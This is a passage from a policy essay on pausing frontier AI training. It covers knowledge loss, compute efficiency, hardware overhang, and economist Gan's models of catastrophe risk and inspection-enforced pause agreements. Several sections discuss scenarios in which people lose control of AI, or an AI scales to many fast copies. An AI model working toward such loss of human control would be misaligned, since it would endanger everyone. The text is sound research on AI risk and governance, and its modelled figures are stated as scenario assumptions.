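Managers recognised the danger and allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 they discovered that the final batches had problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million:

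- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute material
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* highlights the explanation that Los Alamos published in 2009. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they thought they were doing would not have been enough.

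Critics of the weapons programme think people made too much of this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the auditors found terrible management and no lack of technical expertise. The auditors wrote that better management might have avoided the delay, but they also wrote that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The loss meant somebody had to relearn the process, and poor management made the relearning late and expensive. By June 2009, the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis regarded the problem as solved (*Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, 2009).

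The $69 million was only about 2 percent of the refurbishment programme's estimated $3.1 billion cost. But the United States still had the warheads, the laboratories and thousands of people in related work. A country that had given up all of these would have had much more to rebuild. To prevent such losses of knowledge, Los Alamos has a research centre for preserving weapons knowledge and is trying to change how it teaches new staff (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

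### Written and unwritten knowledge in AI

Much more of the knowledge needed to build AI is written down than was ever the case for the bomb. Researchers have published the main methods, and programmers share the code. Released model weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint, because people can run the model without knowing how its developers trained it.

Training the most capable new models takes skills that are harder to copy. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. By working on large runs, engineers learn to recognise such faults and to tell a harmless disturbance from the start of a failed run. Some of this knowledge is written down, as when Meta published its figures. Companies keep other methods secret, and those could be lost if the few companies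 that have the records closed.

Making the chips depends even more on practice. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It had to send experienced technicians from Taiwan, even though it could give the factory any document it owned. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

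A pause on training would not necessarily weaken these skills. Phones and ordinary computers also need advanced chips, so the chip factories would stay busy. Companies would still run existing models in large data centres and keep the crews who maintain the centres. The skill most at risk would be training very large models, because staff would have no large runs to work on. Even that skill would fade slowly, since most of the engineers would still be working somewhere after a two-year pause, though many would have retired after twenty years.

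Existing models would also preserve some of the skill. They can write and correct training code, and their abilities would not be lost through retirement, as the Fogbank workers' were. It is uncertain how much they could replace experienced engineers, because the unwritten part of a skill is the part least likely to appear in a model's training data.

### How much compute a given ability needs

The physical side of AI development matters less if people can get the same result with fewer chips. Better methods have steadily reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of nearly 3 a year, with a plausible range of about 2 to 5. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty.

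A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a much higher rate for catch-up progress, with the cost of an ability falling 16- to 60-fold a year once a leading developer has reached it. Followers can use the leader's published methods and may train on its models' answers, so they spend much less on exploration.

These rates lead to very different results for a training run that needs 36 units of compute today:

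| Yearly fall in compute needed | Units needed after one year | Units needed after two years | Time until one unit is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 4 | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 6 | 1 | 2 years |
| 16 times | 2.3 | 0.14 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.9 years |

At Epoch AI's rate, a developer using 1/36 as many chips as a leading company could match today's result in two years if its chips were equally good and it trained for as long. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait further.

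But the requirement falls only because people keep finding better methods. If all AI research stopped, the best known method would still need 36 units two years later. Developers who had not yet adopted that method could read about it and catch up, but their progress would then stop, so the catch-up rates could not continue for long.

Most proposals would restrict large training runs but leave much other research legal. Scientists could keep testing ideas on small models and publishing their findings. People disagree about how much these restrictions would slow progress. Some improvements help only at large scale, and researchers would struggle to find or test them without large runs. But some people think a small team could find a far more efficient way to train AI on modest equipment. If the computing power needed for a given training run fell by a factor of 6 each year, a run that needs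 36 units today would need one unit after two years. If a pause cut the yearly factor to 1.5, the run would still need 16 units after two years, and the requirement would take almost nine years to fall to one unit.

A government could slow progress further by banning the research itself or its publication, but this would restrict much more and be harder to enforce. A ban also could not withdraw methods that researchers had already published. Each published improvement is as permanent as a released model, and it reduces the hardware a secret project would need.

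### What lasts and what needs a supply

Published methods, shared code and released weights are effectively permanent, as is the knowledge that training very large models on very large amounts of data works. But the ability to train a more capable model depends on a continuing supply of chips, electricity and experienced people. Chips eventually fail, and a country that could not replace them would slowly lose the ability to do large training runs, even if it still had every relevant paper.

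Governments that wanted to make AI development hard to resume would have to do far more than stop training runs. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes irreversible disarmament as taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. For AI, this could mean closing the most advanced chip factories, scrapping their machines and letting their staff disperse. Rebuilding this capacity would probably take many years.

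Those years would give other governments time to notice that a country was preparing to restart. They would also delay everyone if researchers found a safe way to continue, much as the loss of construction crews held back American nuclear power after Congress eased the rules. Making AI development harder to resume therefore weakens governments' claim that their restraint is easy to reverse.

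## Models of computing power that accumulates during a pause

If governments stopped only the training of new AI models, chip factories would keep running, and the resulting hardware overhang could make lifting the pause dangerous. The danger depends on how much compute accumulates and how governments end the pause.

### From spare chips to a sudden jump

The argument needs five premises:

1. Companies keep buying chips during the pause, and the chips keep improving.
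2. The pause really does hold back training.
3. The pause ends suddenly, and no new limits replace it.
4. Developers can quickly turn the extra compute into more capable models.
5. Rapid progress after a pause is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

If developers' compute keeps doubling every six months during a 24-month pause, it grows by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. Research would speed up by less than that, because people still have to think of the experiments that chips run. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, research would resume √16 = 4 times as fast as when it stopped. Under the same assumptions, a five-year pause would multiply compute by 1,024 and research speed by 32.

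Without a pause, research would also have reached four times its original speed after two years, but developers would have spent those years testing and selling the intermediate models.

### One developer and a year's delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put numbers on these premises in two working papers from November 2026, which have not been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

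Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one developer through a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The developer divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Its progress follows the equation

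speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for capability research).

Research productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better models help to build their successors. The danger in any month is

(danger of running the current model + danger of each step forward × speed of progress) × e⁻ˢ,

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. This danger is a hazard, roughly the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI if they have not lost it already. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

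The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. They are a takeoff period that lasts 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance that it ends in catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that half of the danger comes from running models and half from advancing to stronger ones, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when progress is fastest. He says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower median risks, of 5 to 10 percent.

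Suppose the developer stops for 12 months at the start and, to isolate the effect of the extra compute, that safety research achieves nothing. Running the first model for another year adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But the developer resumes with four times the compute and twice the research speed, and by these equations it finishes in about 11 months instead of 18. It spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from the cumulative hazard. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent because of the overhang.

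If the pause starts later, its benefit stays about the same, but waiting adds more risk because the developer is running a more dangerous model. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 therefore raises the risk overall.

Slowing down without stopping gives a worse result than the early pause. If the developer limits capability research to 7.7 percent of its compute instead of the usual half, it finishes a year later. If safety research still achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones.

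### If haste itself is dangerous

These results rely on Gan's assumption that the danger of advancing depends on how far the developer goes, not on how fast it gets there. This assumption leaves out the critics' main worry. In Gan's model, a developer that rushes through five new AI models in a month faces no more danger from advancing than one that takes a year over them.

Suppose instead that each step becomes more dangerous in proportion to the developer's speed. At full speed without a pause, advancing accounts for 0.693 of the cumulative hazard. After the 12-month pause, the developer crosses every level of capability at least 35 percent faster, so the hazard from advancing grows by at least 0.245. This exceeds the pause's net reduction of 0.173 under the previous assumption, so the pause now raises the risk.

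Gan acknowledges that a hazard of this kind could reverse his result. He also cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Nobody has measured how the danger of a new model depends on the time its developers spent with the previous one.

In the model, what people learn during the pause matters far more than the chips that accumulate. If the developer moves its research compute into safety for the year and then advances at its old pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict outside risk assessment could cut the danger to about 40 percent, so the drop isn't evidence that safety research works this well.

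The best time to pause also depends on assumptions about safety research. In the main scenario, pausing at the start is best. But if safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge lost its value, the best time to begin the pause would be month 9.2. This variant somewhat supports Bostrom's preference for a short wait once the capability exists.

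### When two rivals stop together

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader. Its speed is

its own research + 10.6 percent of the remaining gap per month.

In the model, ideas that spread from the leader's work at first supply 81 percent of the follower's progress, but that share falls as the gap closes. A follower that is only six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

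If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same while each accumulates compute, so a follower that secretly resumes work catches up sooner the longer it has waited. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year of the pause and to 5.74 after two. This leaves the leader less and less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan then asks when inspections can hold such an agreement together. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, and the country left waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race. With a probability *p* of timely detection, cheating does not pay if

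*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries have to pay for more frequent inspections to keep *p* that high. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The cost reaches this limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

Changing one assumption at a time moves that date a great deal:

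| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 |

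Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more from keeping it. Even then, cooperation lasts less than half as long as the five-year pause in Plan A. The length of the takeoff period matters much less, since doubling it to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

The payoffs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. They are based on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries cooperate and 40 percent if both race. The model's takeoff scenario gives 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race. With those figures, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not deter the other country.

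A 32 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it also means that a country that cheats anyway will go undetected 68 percent of the time. Few governments would rely on those odds if they thought their survival was at stake.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as a rival passes the level at which the country stopped. In his scenario, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the start still finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If the goal is to finish first, the follower gains little by cheating.

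A mutual pause reduces the risk more if the first country to succeed ends the danger everywhere, perhaps because it can then protect the world from other systems. In that case, a 24-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the follower still has to complete its own development, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 79 percent.

### The search for past overhangs

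In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for hardware overhangs in other technologies. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, he examined several hundred graphs of cost and performance, looking for a steady trend that an outside event had interrupted, followed by rapid catching up as engineers used inputs that had improved during the interruption. He found no good example.

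The closest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and apart from a new record in 1947, it made little progress until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its old trend, and then stalled again. Few people had spent much money on record-breaking cars, so the long delay may partly reflect a lack of interest.

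Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned the sale of alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved greatly in those years, so brewers and distillers might have been able to produce much more cheaply afterwards. But Americans drank less after the ban than before it. He could not find the price data needed to test the idea properly.

The burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 looks more like an overhang, but it would not appear in graphs of cost or performance, and better equipment was not its main cause.

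The search is less conclusive than the number of graphs suggests. Only a technology that outsiders halted and later allowed to resume could show an overhang, and Heninger names very few of those. If the graphs included five such technologies, and such pauses led to an overhang a third of the time, the chance of finding none would be (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent. His colleague Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), doubts that a close historical match exists.

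People who worry about an overhang can also reply that AI differs from cars and alcohol because compute is its main bottleneck. A jet engine is useless in a car until someone designs a car around it, but developers have often improved their models by using similar methods with more compute. A reader's comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in 2023, estimates that a training run after a three-year pause could be effectively more than 32,000 times as large, with chips contributing a factor of 64, better methods another 64 and larger budgets 8.

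That estimate assumes three new generations of graphics chips in three years, each four times as fast as the last. Nvidia has released a generation about every two years, which would reduce the gain from chips from 64-fold to 8-fold and the total gain to about 4,000-fold. This would still be an enormous jump if developers could use all of it at once.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues mainly that a pause would weaken everything AI progress depends on. Chipmakers would have less reason to design faster chips or build factories, investors would spend less on research, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would therefore have less to catch up with when the pause ended. AI Impacts makes the same point about demand for chips, noting that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's specialised TPU chips.

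Several readers of the essay disagreed. One pointed out that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and that people would still want to run existing models. Another thought that cuts in chip research would take years to appear because companies had already made commitments. A third argued that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs and leave about 90 percent of the overhang in place, since research on chips and methods would continue.

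The point about video games is weaker now, since Nvidia made less than a tenth of its revenue from them in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Demand for running existing models is a stronger reply. Hospitals, banks and software companies would keep using AI even if nobody could train a better version, and many would still be finding new uses for it.

Weaker demand would probably shrink the overhang without removing it. If the pause lengthened the doubling time of compute from six months to twelve, compute would grow 4-fold over two years instead of 16-fold, and research would resume at twice its old speed instead of four times. The improvements in training methods discussed earlier would add to this if research on smaller models remained legal.

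### The old rate or the old path

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. In the other, developers quickly return to the path they would have followed without a pause. He thinks the truth lies in between but does not know where.

One of his tests is to ask how good a model developers could have built in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, a lack of compute holds progress back, and a pause that lets compute accumulate will end in a jump in capabilities. If it would have been much worse, developers also need time to improve their methods and learn from smaller models.

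Heninger gives several reasons to doubt a full return to the old path. A very large training run goes better if the same team has recently completed one a tenth of the size. Earlier models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and supply data about how people use AI, and developers would lose some of this during a pause. Investors and students would also take a ban as a sign that the field has no future. He expects the money to return faster than the people, and thinks that progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate.

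Gan's equations give a result between the two pictures. After a 24-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, the developer needs about 6.5 months to finish instead of 18. It finishes in month 30.5, so the pause delays completion by 12.5 months.

Safety researchers get a year longer before the most powerful AI arrives, but nearly a year less with the increasingly capable models that come just before it. Whether this is a good exchange depends on when they learn most. According to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, safety researchers lose useful time to a pause only if developers use up the overhang much faster than they would have crossed the dangerous levels without one. The essay argues that this is unlikely because chips, methods and staff would all have fallen behind. It does happen in Gan's scenario, because he assumes compute grows just as fast during a pause.

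### Does racing avoid the problem?

Some people have used the overhang argument to call for faster development. They reason that if the most advanced AI always needs a large share of the world's chips, nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies of it, and society has time to adapt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from apes, but once people could build an industrial civilisation, other animals had no time to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might likewise find far more efficient methods, and the same chips could then run a thousand systems, each faster than the original.

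They also point out that training creates its own overhang, because a developer needs many more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it. Once training ends, those chips can run many copies. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run one copy on about 8, which means the training chips could have run about 1,250 copies.

This is a good reason to doubt that racing keeps progress gradual, but a pause that lets chips accumulate would still be dangerous. If a developer had 16 times as many chips after two years, it could also run 16 times as many copies of whatever model it trained next. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this problem because, as Bostrom notes, they want a ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better methods.

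Their main objection is that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building one sooner does not solve that problem. They add that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then later rushed to build far more computing capacity, which makes an overhang larger. His conduct is a reason to question his sincerity, but it does not affect whether the argument is correct.

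### Limiting chips, or lifting the pause in steps

Governments could try to prevent a jump by limiting chips as well as training, or by loosening the limits on training gradually. Applied to a 24-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, Gan's equations give these approximate times:

| What governments do | Months of development after the pause | Month in which development finishes |
|---|---|---|
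| No pause | 18 | 18 |
| Pause training, then lift every limit at once | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| Pause training, then let the cap on research compute double every three months | 13 | 37 |
| Pause training, then hold developers to their old schedule | 18 | 42 |
| Freeze compute too, and let it grow again at once | 18 | 42 |
| Freeze compute too, but growth takes a year to resume | 25 | 49 |

Freezing total compute removes the cause of the overhang. In Gan's agreement model, it would also stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, because the visible gap between the countries does not change and only compute growth speeds up a secret advance. Both countries would have to accept the freeze, and inspectors would have to monitor chip factories and sales as well as training.

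One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* preferred a pause on building chip factories because a company cannot make up a five-year delay in building a factory as easily as a delay in writing software. But this would also make the pause harder to reverse, because governments could lift it at once and developers would still have to wait for new factories. The pause would also affect people who want chips for purposes other than AI.

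Lifting a pause gradually does not restrict chip factories. Stein-Perlman recommends replacing a fixed limit that ends suddenly with either a limit on training compute that rises over time or safety audits of large training runs. The faster the limit rises, the sooner developers can use all the chips they own. In the table's example, available compute is 16 times the cap when the pause ends and keeps doubling every six months. A cap that doubled every three months would take another two years to reach the available compute, and development would already have finished by then.

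Developers held to their old schedule after a pause need only a small share of their compute to follow it. After a one-year pause, the developer in Gan's model has four times as much compute, so it can retrace its original path with one eighth of the total instead of half. After a two-year pause, it needs one thirty-second. The rest can serve customers or go into safety research, so the chips accumulated during the pause can be used to make development safer.

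Gan uses this to test whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, his final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers could close that gap in 17.2 months if every chip were used for safety research, and the two promises allow 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no schedule can keep both promises.

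How much customers lose also depends on that productivity. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed figure, the plan that keeps both promises with the smallest loss to customers devotes 7.5 months entirely to safety. The developer then uses 21 percent of its compute to retrace its old path and 40 percent for safety. This leaves 39 percent for customers, who lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research might be only 69 percent as productive, the developer has to devote a full year to safety and then put all its spare compute into it. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and their five-year loss rises to 13 percent. In both cases, Gan puts the remaining chance of catastrophe at about 8 percent if productivity turns out to be the lowest the regulator allowed for.

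A capped restart would be difficult to enforce. After a two-year pause, a developer that broke the cap could multiply its research compute by 16 overnight, using chips it already owned. Inspectors would also have to tell safety research from capability research, which is harder than telling whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. A rising cap could stall at any increase, as could Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.
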